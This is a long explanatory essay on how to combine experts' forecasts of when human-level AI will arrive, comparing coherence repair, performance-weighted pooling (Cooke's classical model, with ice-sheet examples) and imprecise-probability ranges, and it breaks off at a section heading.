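In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (2001), Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None gave coherent estimates. The researchers replaced each student's estimates with nearby coherent ones, which were reliably more accurate.

Predd and colleagues tested their faster method on five existing sets of forecasts. These came from MBA students (stock prices), other students (economic indicators), basketball fans (two Houston Rockets games) and Houston homeowners (local house prices and pollution). Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 combinations such as "p and q" or "p or not q". The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could compare average Brier scores before and after repair.

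| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person repaired separately | Plain average of the panel | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

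Correcting each person's answers separately reduced the Brier score by 9% to 19%. Correcting the whole panel's answers together gave a Brier score 3% to 14% lower than the plain average did. So for four of the five subjects, averaging accounted for more of the improvement over the original answers than making the average coherent did.

These are useful gains, but the repaired forecasts were still not good. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The MBA students and the homeowners did worse than that before the repair, and the repaired stock forecasts were barely better, at 0.245.

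The theorem also guarantees that repair lowers the Brier score, so these results show only how large the gain is. A fairer test uses a measure that repair isn't certain to improve. Predd and colleagues took the average probability that people gave to events that happened and subtracted the average for events that didn't. Repairing each person's answers separately improved this measure in all five subject areas, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks. This is good evidence that the incoherent answers contained information that repair brought out. Repairing the whole panel's answers together did less well than individual repair in four of the five areas, and for economic indicators it was no better than leaving the answers unrepaired.

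These experiments were very different from forecasting HLMI. Participants contradicted themselves about combinations of events within one sitting, and the outcomes were soon known. In ESPAI, the conflicts are between groups of people who answered different questions about events decades away. The experiments make it more plausible that inconsistent answers are worth correcting, but they don't test the correction that ESPAI would need.

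### Consistent but wrong

Even a perfect repair would make forecasts consistent but not necessarily accurate. The repaired panel's answer of 16% for both events is coherent, but so is another forecaster's answer of 90% for both. If HLMI and FAOL both arrive within 20 years, the panel will have a summed Brier score of 1.411 and the more confident forecaster will have one of 0.02. The guaranteed gain of 0.039 from the repair is tiny compared with that difference. Collins, Mandel and colleagues report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that early studies found no consistent relationship between people's coherence and their accuracy. They think those studies were too small to detect one. Later studies did find a relationship, which is why some analysts give more weight to coherent people.

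Repair can also do harm if the analyst has the logic wrong. The guarantee depends on HLMI implying FAOL. Suppose respondents understood FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. Machines could then be able to do every task while most people still had jobs, so HLMI without FAOL would be a possible fourth outcome. In that outcome the repaired answers score worse than the originals, 0.731 against 0.490. The analyst would have changed probabilities that the panel was right to set far apart. Repair can't settle whether the questions are about logically related events, so the analyst has to decide that before starting.

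The assumption about disruption raises a smaller problem of the same kind. A 20% chance of disruption would lower the panel's 30% for HLMI to 24% overall, and the repair should then give 13% for both events instead of 16%.

Even when the logic is right, least squares depends on assumptions about the errors. Predd and colleagues note that it gives the statistically most likely answer if each number is a true probability plus random noise of the same size everywhere. But a question format that makes everyone's dates later introduces a bias, which doesn't average out as the sample grows. If fixed-probability questions were accurate and fixed-year questions weren't, averaging them would move half of the error from the fixed-year answers to the fixed-probability answers. Equal noise is also an odd assumption, because it makes an answer of 2% as likely to be off by 14 points as an answer of 30%.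 The repair roughly halves the panel's probability for HLMI but multiplies its probability for FAOL by eight.

The result also depends on how many people answered each question, because each answer adds a term to the sum. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. If 30% and 2% were the averages of groups of that size, the repair would give about 21% for both events. AI Impacts decided how many people would get each question, and that decision has nothing to do with when HLMI will arrive. An analyst can avoid this by giving the two questions equal weight, but that adds a choice that isn't part of the method.

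The analyst also has to choose what "nearest" means. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an epidemiologist who gives a 50% chance to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 10% to no pandemic. Squared distance adds the same amount to each, giving 70% and 30%. Another common measure, the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, multiplies both by the same factor, giving 83% and 17%. For HLMI, if the analyst replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is also proper, the nearest coherent answer to 30% and 2% becomes about 9% for both events. Pettigrew shows that squared distance fits naturally with plain averaging, which gives a reason to use it only to people who already favour averaging.

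An analyst who doubts that the errors are symmetrical can use another approach that Lindley and colleagues describe. She starts with her own coherent probabilities and treats the experts' answers as evidence, rather than trying to recover what the experts really believe. If she thinks many people misread the FAOL question, she can give the HLMI answers more weight. This is more flexible than least squares, but the final date then depends partly on her own views about AI and surveys.

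### Asking the experts to make the correction

It may be better to involve the experts while they are still answering, since they know what they meant. Survey software could immediately fit a curve to each person's answers, as ESPAI's analysts do afterwards. It could show Dana the curve for her three dates, 2032, 2045 and 2085, along with the roughly 80% chance of HLMI by 2065 that the curve implies, and let her move the curve if she disagrees.

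The software could also ask Dana the question in both formats. Suppose she names 2045 as the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, but later gives only 30% when asked for the probability of HLMI by 2045. Least squares would set the probability at 40%. Dana might agree, or she might realize that she had ignored the possibility that HLMI will never arrive when she named a year, and settle on 30%. Similarly, someone who gives 30% to HLMI and 2% to FAOL could explain that she had been thinking about when employers would replace their workers, in which case her answers would not need correcting.

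The spacing of the questions matters. Collins and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which students judged related statements, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. The related statements came one after another in one experiment and far apart in the other. They conclude that coherence is less useful as a sign of knowledge when the method of asking makes it trivial to achieve. If Dana's two questions came together, she could make her second answer match her first by simple arithmetic, without thinking about AI again. A surveyor who wants two separate estimates of her belief should therefore space out the questions, record both answers and only then show her the conflict.

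One risk of feedback is that respondents may accept whatever curve they see, especially in a survey designed to take a few minutes. The gamma curves that ESPAI uses always climb towards 100%, so people who think HLMI may never arrive would need a way to say that the curve is wrong. AI Impacts has not tried feedback in any published round, so we don't know from ESPAI whether it would close the gap between formats or make the forecasts more accurate. AI Impacts could test this in a future round by giving feedback to a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves' forecasts of AI milestones due within a year or two.

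## Second view: test the experts and weight them

Averaging gives every expert equal weight. People who hold the second view think this wastes information, because some experts are far better than others at judging how much they know. They would first ask each expert some questions with checkable answers, then give more weight to the experts who did well.

Experts differ a great deal in how well calibrated they are. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies in which 516 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. Only 133 of the experts passed a standard test of calibration, although most studies had one or two who did. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) notes that the people who pass are not always the eminent ones.

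### How the classical model sets the weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed a method for testing and weighting experts in the 1980s and called it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Cooke (2016) gives the details in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

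The analyst starts with seed questions, which are about quantities in the experts' field whose true values the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. For example, one ice-sheet panel estimated the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every seed question, and does the same for the questions that matter.

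Her three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how often the true values land in each interval and computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the probability she gave to an interval and sᵢ is the share of true values that landed there. A standard table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into a p-value, which is her calibration score. It is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

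Suppose Dana and Omar each answer ten seed questions. One true value falls below Dana's 5% quantile, four fall between that and her median, four between her median and her 95% quantile, and one above it. The formula gives 0.89, which makes her calibration score 0.83. Omar's ranges are narrower, and the corresponding counts are two, three, three and two. The formula gives 6.22, which makes his score 0.10.

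An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which measures how tightly the expert concentrates her probability. For each question, the analyst uses a scale that covers the whole panel's answers and the true value, with a margin at each end. The score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to an interval and wᵢ is the fraction of the scale that the interval covers. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions. If Dana's quantiles are typically at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, she scores 0.23. If Omar's are at 40, 50 and 60, he scores 1.15.

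Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The last column of the table shows what would have happened to Omar if two more true values had fallen outside his ranges.

| | Dana | Omar | Omar with two more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
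| Product | 0.187 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| Weight in a pool of two | 62% | 38% | 1% |

Experts also get no weight if their calibration score is below a cut-off, however precise their answers. A cut-off of 0.2, for example, would exclude Omar. Cooke showed that with a cut-off, experts maximize their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off, so the analyst usually tries each possible level and keeps the one that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions.

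If only Dana and Omar meet the cut-off, the pooled forecast is a weighted average of their curves. Dana gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 and Omar gives it 30%, so the pool gives 42%, close to the plain average of 40%. If Omar had two more misses on the seed questions, the pool would give almost 50%. Calibration scores are so sensitive to misses that a couple of seed questions can decide whose view of HLMI counts.

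Experts in Cooke's model answer only fixed-probability questions, so the method avoids the conflict between formats without resolving it. If naming a year leads people to give dates that are too early, seed questions about dates should expose this, and the experts most affected would get less weight. But the analyst never adjusts anyone's answers, so if every expert's curve is too early, no choice of weights can make the combined forecast late enough. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoid the word "calibration" partly because engineers take it to mean that kind of adjustment.

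### Whether weighting beats a plain average

A weighted pool will usually look good on the questions that set its weights. To test it fairly, an analyst needs other questions with known answers, but the questions that matter rarely resolve in time. Researchers therefore calculate the weights from about 80% of the seed questions, test the pool on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. With ten seed questions there are 45 splits.

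Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. By 2019 Cooke and colleagues had extended the count to 42 of 49, which would almost never happen by chance. Each method was scored by the product of its calibration and information. Equal weights did slightly better on calibration alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won overall because their ranges were narrower. Both calibration scores are respectable, and a narrower range is useful if it is still well calibrated. But someone using the forecasts to prepare for an unusually early HLMI might reasonably prefer the wider range.

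Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first questioned whether the weights would work on new questions, found that they performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they looked at 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others, a method that Colson and Cooke object is biased against performance weights.

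They illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have done equally well, so the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the second's weight, which raises the pool's chance of heads to 68%. The analyst then tests the pool on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the pool always looks worse than it is.

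The objection is sound, but most of the favourable evidence still comes from people who developed or use the method. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran the broadest test by others. They tried every split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of the studies. Mazzuchi later co-wrote the 2019 paper with Cooke.

Cooke and colleagues also tested more directly whether skill is real. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times per study, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the differences between experts were only luck, a real panel should look like a shuffled one. But if some experts are consistently good, shuffling should spoil their records by mixing in other people's mistakes. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would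 produce that result in two or three studies.

This is strong evidence that experts differ in skill, but it does not refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues say it does. An analyst can accept that some experts are better and still doubt that ten or fifteen questions will show which ones. In one of their own studies, a panel on ice sheets with 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each possible set of 13. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

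### Ice sheets

Forecasts of melting ice, like forecasts of HLMI, concern an event that is decades away and without close precedent, but that governments have to plan for anyway. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, applied Cooke's model to such forecasts. They asked 26 experts how fast the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would be adding to sea level in 2100, and 13 answered. From the weighted answers, they estimated that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

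De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that this range hid how little the experts agreed. For both parts of Antarctica, the weighted upper estimates were close to the top of the panel's answers because a few experts with very high estimates had high weights. De Vries and van de Wal instead treated all the experts equally, repeatedly drawing low, middle and high estimates from the spread of the panel's answers and building a new distribution from each draw. The typical upper estimate was then 53 cm instead of 84 cm.

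They also showed that the weights were only part of the problem. Three quantiles don't determine a whole curve, so the analysts had to choose its shape. The usual choice needs a minimum value, which nobody had asked the experts for. Changing that minimum changed the top of the range more than the middle.

| Treatment of the 2013 answers | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|
| Published result, performance weights | 84 cm |
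| Same weighted answers, minimum chosen to fit them exactly | 117 cm |
| Same weighted answers, minimum rate set at −3 mm a year | 70 cm |
| Equal treatment of all experts | 53 cm |

In their reply, *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) corrected de Vries and van de Wal's claim that the weights depended partly on how the experts rated themselves. The questionnaire asked for these ratings, but the analysts ignored them and used only the seed questions.

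They argued mainly that the equal treatment amounted to averaging the experts' quantiles, which tends to produce overconfident ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range of about 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement. Pools made by averaging quantiles failed the standard calibration test in 18 of 33 studies with seed questions.

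This is a good reason to distrust 53 cm, but it doesn't show that 84 cm is right. Bamber and his co-authors said that their software had not required the analysts to choose a minimum. They accepted that other curves were possible but did not pursue the question further. Colson and Cooke later found that equal weights did better than performance weights on held-out seed questions in seven panels, including the 2013 panel.

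Proper equal weighting would not necessarily have produced a lower estimate either. Bamber and colleagues describe a follow-up with nine experts in which averaging everyone's distributions gave a mean rise of 61.5 cm by 2100 under 3°C of warming, with a 90% range of 24–112 cm. Weighting by performance gave all the weight to two experts and lowered the mean to 33.5 cm and the range to 7–72 cm.

For the larger exercise in 2018, Bamber and colleagues gathered 22 experts in two workshops, one in Washington and one near London. They set aside the answers of two who had misunderstood the task and scored the other 20 on 16 seed questions. The cut-off that maximized the pool's score would have left only two experts. The researchers wanted both workshops represented, so they chose a lower cut-off, which left eight. Their results were stable when they removed any one expert or seed question, and the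 two cut-offs gave only modestly different forecasts. Weighting everyone equally would have made the ranges very roughly twice as wide as under the best-scoring cut-off.

The eight experts' pooled estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100 with 5°C of warming, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. With 2°C, the estimate was 26 cm, with a range of 3 to 81 cm. Once the researchers included other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, the range for total sea-level rise under 5°C was 62 to 238 cm.

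So even after strict selection, the experts' uncertainty was very large, and it had grown since the 2013 study. Nor can any cut-off ensure that experts who accurately judge their uncertainty about recent glacier measurements will do the same for the collapse of an ice sheet. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that it can be difficult to check experts against known data when the subject is "never-before-observed phenomena driven by poorly understood processes".

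### Coherence as a substitute for a track record

When there are no outcomes to check, an analyst can still check whether people contradict themselves. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor did this with their 16,000 election forecasters. They gave less weight to people whose answers were further from the nearest coherent set, which is the same distance that coherent repair is meant to minimize. They also tried weighting people by how close they were to the consensus. Both methods gave more accurate forecasts than a plain average.

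Suppose Dana gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 35% chance. Her answers are coherent, so her distance is zero. Omar gives 30% and 2%, the incoherent pair from the repair example. His answers are about 0.2 away from the nearest coherent ones. If the analyst halves a person's weight for every 0.1 of distance, Omar gets about a quarter of Dana's weight.

Most surveys don't ask enough related questions to weight experts by their coherence, so Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) added some in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They used the extra answers to make each person's probabilities coherent and then to weight the people, which improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. ESPAI's researchers already used a very crude version of this weighting when they excluded the 196 people whose probabilities fell over time. They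 can't go much further, because hardly anyone answers about both HLMI and FAOL or in both question formats.

Coherence can be a sign of skill because knowledge tends to produce it. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give him a probability of 100% and Buzz Aldrin 0%, and these answers fit together without any effort. Someone who is guessing has to make up each number and may not notice that the numbers conflict. Collins, Mandel and colleagues distinguish such questions from tasks in which following the rules of probability is itself part of getting the right answer, such as combining several statistics.

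Forecasts of HLMI are a less promising case because nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. A person can be coherent because they think carefully about AI, are good at arithmetic, or give 1% to everything. The test can also penalize people for a badly worded question. For example, the analyst would reduce Omar's weight even if he gave FAOL 2% only because he thought the question was about adoption.

### Seed questions for AI

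Good seed questions for AI would come from the experts' own field, resolve within a year or two and have numerical answers. Candidates include benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, the price of running a model, the computing power used to train the largest model and the narrower milestones in ESPAI. The 2018 ice-sheet team spent more time agreeing on seed questions than generating them. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to a large group and hoping that enough people reply. Following their advice would mean replacing ESPAI's thousands of brief responses with long interviews of perhaps ten or twenty people.

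In AI, many of these quantities also move together, but the calibration score treats ten seed questions as ten separate tests. If the outcomes are independent, four or more will exceed a well-calibrated expert's 95% quantiles about once in a thousand tries. If a single surprise, such as a new way to train models, pushes all ten up at once, the chance rises to one in twenty. An analyst who ignored this could exclude a good forecaster for a single mistake.

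Two forecasting projects have produced track records on questions like these. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts between June and October 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

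Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that language models did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

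Weights based on all 38 questions would not have reflected this difference, so seed questions for HLMI should be about AI. Weights based only on the AI questions would have reduced the error, but the combined forecast would still have been too low because nearly everyone in both groups guessed too low.

The second project is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. It asked 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, helped to analyse the results.

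| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

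Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so the last figure in that row may be out of date. The ranges for the benchmarks were about the right width, which is better than most experts did in Cooke's studies, although only a minority of participants gave ranges. But revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, and 42% of the ranges missed it.

Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks equally well. The later group's average score was 0.06, compared with −0.01 for the earlier group. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project observes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that, since participants were about right on benchmarks, one might naively conclude that HLMI is on course for 2030. The same reasoning would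 justify just as much confidence in the later dates.

### Why short-run scores may not show who is right about HLMI

Forecasters can expect the same benchmark results next year but disagree about what those results imply for when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who argued that it was several decades away. A large part of their disagreement is over whether high benchmark scores bring HLMI much closer. If both give the same forecast for FrontierMath, they will be equally accurate, and the analyst will learn nothing about whose arrival forecast to trust.

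In the AI Digest survey, the early camp expected somewhat faster progress on benchmarks than the other camp did. But differences this small take a long time to show which camp is right. Suppose each year's results are 1.2 times as likely if one camp is right as if the other is. Someone who starts out undecided would have about 55% confidence in the favoured camp after one year. Even if every year's results favoured the same camp and were independent of earlier years' results, reaching 90% would take 12 years, which is too slow to be useful if HLMI is coming by 2030.

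Similarly, the tournament's participants disagreed most about AI when they forecast the risk of human extinction by 2100, but those most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. More questions of the same kind would not separate them. An analyst would do better to ask each group in advance what it expects to see that the other doesn't, and turn the answers into seed questions. These could cover revenue, the share of paid work that AI does, and how much it speeds up AI research.

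Even then, the analyst would be assuming that people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over twenty. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament"*, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to test this by comparing participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2047, three years before the last of those questions resolve.

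## Third view: accept that the beliefs are vague and report ranges

Correcting experts' answers and weighting experts by their records both assume that each expert has an exact probability to report. People who hold the third view doubt this. Dana may be unable to say, from what she knows about AI, whether the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 30%, 50% or something in between. If surveyors ask for one number, she will give one, but it will depend partly on how they word the question, and the published figure will be more exact than her belief. On this view, surveyors should ask for ranges and publish them.

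AI forecasters' own work shows that the evidence supports a range of forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to estimate when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched recent evidence, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Dana could average these dates, but she would need weights, and her evidence may not determine those either. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit less than 30%, and calls such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

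Psychologists have a similar account of how people with vague beliefs come up with a number. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, assume that people use the whole of a vague belief where they can, and narrow it to a single point if a task requires one. They write that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". This is a working assumption, but they cite studies in which even numbers had imprecise meanings that varied with context.

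Vagueness can explain why a question's format can change Dana's answer, but not why fixed-year questions have consistently produced later dates in ESPAI. If people picked at random from their ranges, the two formats would agree on average. The formats must also pull people towards one end of their ranges, so the third view still needs some of the first view's account of distortion.

### Lower and upper probabilities

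An imprecise credence is a set of coherent probability functions. For an arrival date, each function is a complete arrival curve. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any function in the set assigns it, and its upper probability is the highest. If the probability of HLMI within 20 years ranges from 30% to 50% across Dana's curves, those are her lower and upper probabilities, and her range for no HLMI in that time is 50% to 70%.

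The set contains more information than the two bounds. Suppose every curve Dana considers makes FAOL 10 points more likely than HLMI. Her range for FAOL is 40% to 60%, which overlaps with her range for HLMI. Someone who saw only the ranges might think she allowed for 50% on HLMI and 40% on FAOL. None of her curves has that combination, which would be incoherent if HLMI implies FAOL.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the bounds as buying and selling prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). If a ticket pays $100 when HLMI arrives within 20 years, Dana's lower probability means she would pay at most $30 for it, and her upper probability means she would sell it for no less than $50. Between those prices, she need not buy or sell. The classic betting argument assumes instead that everyone has one fair price at which they would do both. That assumption let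 a bookmaker take 28 cents from the panel that gave 30% to HLMI and 2% to FAOL. If the panel's range for HLMI had been 2% to 30%, it would have refused to pay more than 2 cents for the $1 HLMI ticket, and the bookmaker's scheme would have failed.

Walley's bounds still have to be consistent with each other. Dana's buying price can't be higher than her selling price, and if she would pay $30 for a ticket on HLMI, she should pay at least $30 for one on anything HLMI implies.

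*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) wrote for its risk assessors, interprets ranges differently. In it, a range of 30% to 50% means that the assessor thinks her probability would end up in that range if she took the time to specify it exactly. This makes a range something like the margin of error on a measurement, which suits the first view well. Under EFSA's interpretation, more time to think should narrow Dana's range, whereas under Walley's she may need more evidence to narrow it.

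A range also differs from uncertainty about which probability is right. If Dana thought that 30%, 40% and 50% were equally likely to be correct, she could average them and report exactly 40%. Wallsten and Budescu also make this distinction, and count that kind of belief as precise.

### Why Levi and Joyce reject exact numbers

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) that people can suspend judgement about probabilities just as they can about facts. A juror with no good reason to believe either of two witnesses need not pick one, and someone whose evidence doesn't favour one probability over another need not commit to either. Levi distinguished this from having an exact credence that is hard to measure, which is how Lindley and his co-authors saw the problem.

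Levi also thought that suspending judgement helps people who disagree. If Dana gives HLMI a 30% chance and Omar gives it 50%, they could agree to treat everything from 30% to 50% as open and see what a joint investigation rules out. If they started from 40% instead, they would be using a number that neither of them has a reason to believe.

In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), James Joyce, another philosopher, based the case for vague beliefs on evidence. A coin that Dana knows is fair and a coin whose bias she knows nothing about may both seem to deserve 50% for heads, but her evidence about them is very different. To be precise about the second coin, she could treat every possible bias as equally likely. She would then have to give equal probability to every number of heads from 0 to 100 in a hundred tosses, and so a 21% chance to 20 heads or fewer. She has no evidence for that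 either. Similarly, an exact arrival curve commits Dana to a definite probability that HLMI will arrive in, say, the spring of 2041.

We can test whether someone has an exact credence by changing the odds slightly. If Dana's probability for HLMI is exactly 40%, she should prefer a lottery with a 41% chance of the same prize to a ticket on HLMI, and prefer the ticket to a lottery with a 39% chance. If she can't choose in either case, 40% describes her belief no better than 39% or 41% does. Defenders of exact credences can respond that an interviewer could make her choose and calculate a number from her choices, but choices she makes only because she has to may reveal little about what she believes.

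### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga set out the best-known objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Someone offers Dana the $100 HLMI ticket for $35. She would pay no more than $30, so she may decline. The same person then offers to buy such a ticket from her for $45. She would accept no less than $50, so she may decline that too. But if she had accepted both offers, the tickets would have cancelled out and she would have gained $10, whatever happened with HLMI.

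Nobody with an exact probability would turn down both offers. Anyone above 35% would buy at $35, anyone below 45% would sell at $45, and every probability falls in at least one of those ranges. In Elga's own example, one bet loses $10 if a hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet reverses the payoffs, so taking both guarantees a $5 gain. He thinks a rational person who knew both bets were coming would accept at least one, and that no plausible rule for choosing with imprecise credences explains why.

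One reply is that Dana should choose a plan for both offers instead of judging each alone. Declining both brings her nothing and accepting both brings her $10, so she should rule out declining both. Elga answers that by the time the second offer comes, the first is in the past. The second bet has the same possible payoffs whether or not she was offered the first. It would be strange if she had to accept it in one case but could decline it in the other.

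Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele respond in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that this requirement is too strict for a series of choices, and that people with imprecise credences can still choose reasonably over time. It also matters that Dana only misses a gain, whereas the incoherent panel was certain to lose money.

Elga's argument is a good reason for a government to judge related decisions together, instead of applying a cautious reading of a range to each one separately. It is a weaker reason to withhold the range, because Dana can honestly report 30% to 50% and still follow a plan that takes both bets.

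### When learning makes a belief vaguer

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), Roger White objected to imprecise credences by showing that new information can turn an exact belief into a vague one, even when the information seems harmless. This effect, called dilation, can arise because a person with imprecise credences learns by updating every probability function in her set.

Omar works at an AI company and knows whether it has a secret model that can replace its researchers. Dana knows so little about this that her probability that it does is a range, 20% to 80%. Omar paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin. Before Dana looks, she gives heads a probability of exactly 50%.

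The coin lands with "yes" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if the model exists, and tails if it doesn't, so Dana must now give the same probability to heads and to the model. For a member of her set that gives the model probability p, the new probability of heads is

0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p.

Her belief about heads has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 20% to 80%. If the coin had shown "no", heads would have meant there was no model, and her range would have been the same. So she knows before looking that her belief will become vaguer whatever she sees.

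This can cost her money. Before looking, she would pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. Afterwards she would pay no more than $20, so she would do better to buy the ticket without looking. Free information shouldn't normally be worth avoiding. White concludes that Dana should keep giving heads 50%, which means her belief about the model can't have been vague.

Joyce replied in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that the word on the coin is evidence about heads. Everyone in the debate would agree that if Dana had given the model exactly 20%, seeing "yes" should have lowered her probability of heads to 20%. If she had given it 80%, the same word should have raised her probability of heads to 80%. Because she doesn't have an exact probability for the model, she can't say whether "yes" makes heads more or less likely. The vagueness was also there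 before the toss, since her probability of heads if "yes" came up already ranged from 20% to 80%.

This explains why dilation happens. It also makes White's alternative look odd, because Dana should not be able to learn from a painted coin that a secret model is exactly 50% likely. But she will still sometimes want to avoid free information if she takes only bets that are favorable under every function in her set.

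A different problem with very wide ranges is that someone who starts with one may never learn from new evidence. Suppose some new result is twice as likely if HLMI is coming within 20 years as if it isn't. A range of 30% to 50% for HLMI within 20 years then becomes 46% to 67%, but a range of 0% to 100% stays where it is, and no ordinary evidence will ever narrow it.

Ranges are also hard to score, which makes it harder to test experts as the second view recommends. If an analyst scores a range of 30% to 50% by whichever end turns out worse, its Brier score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.25 if it doesn't. A single forecast of 40% does better in both cases, with 0.36 and 0.16, so forecasters would stop giving ranges. If the analyst uses the better end instead, a forecaster who always answers 0% to 100% gets a perfect score.

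### Whether people can state ranges

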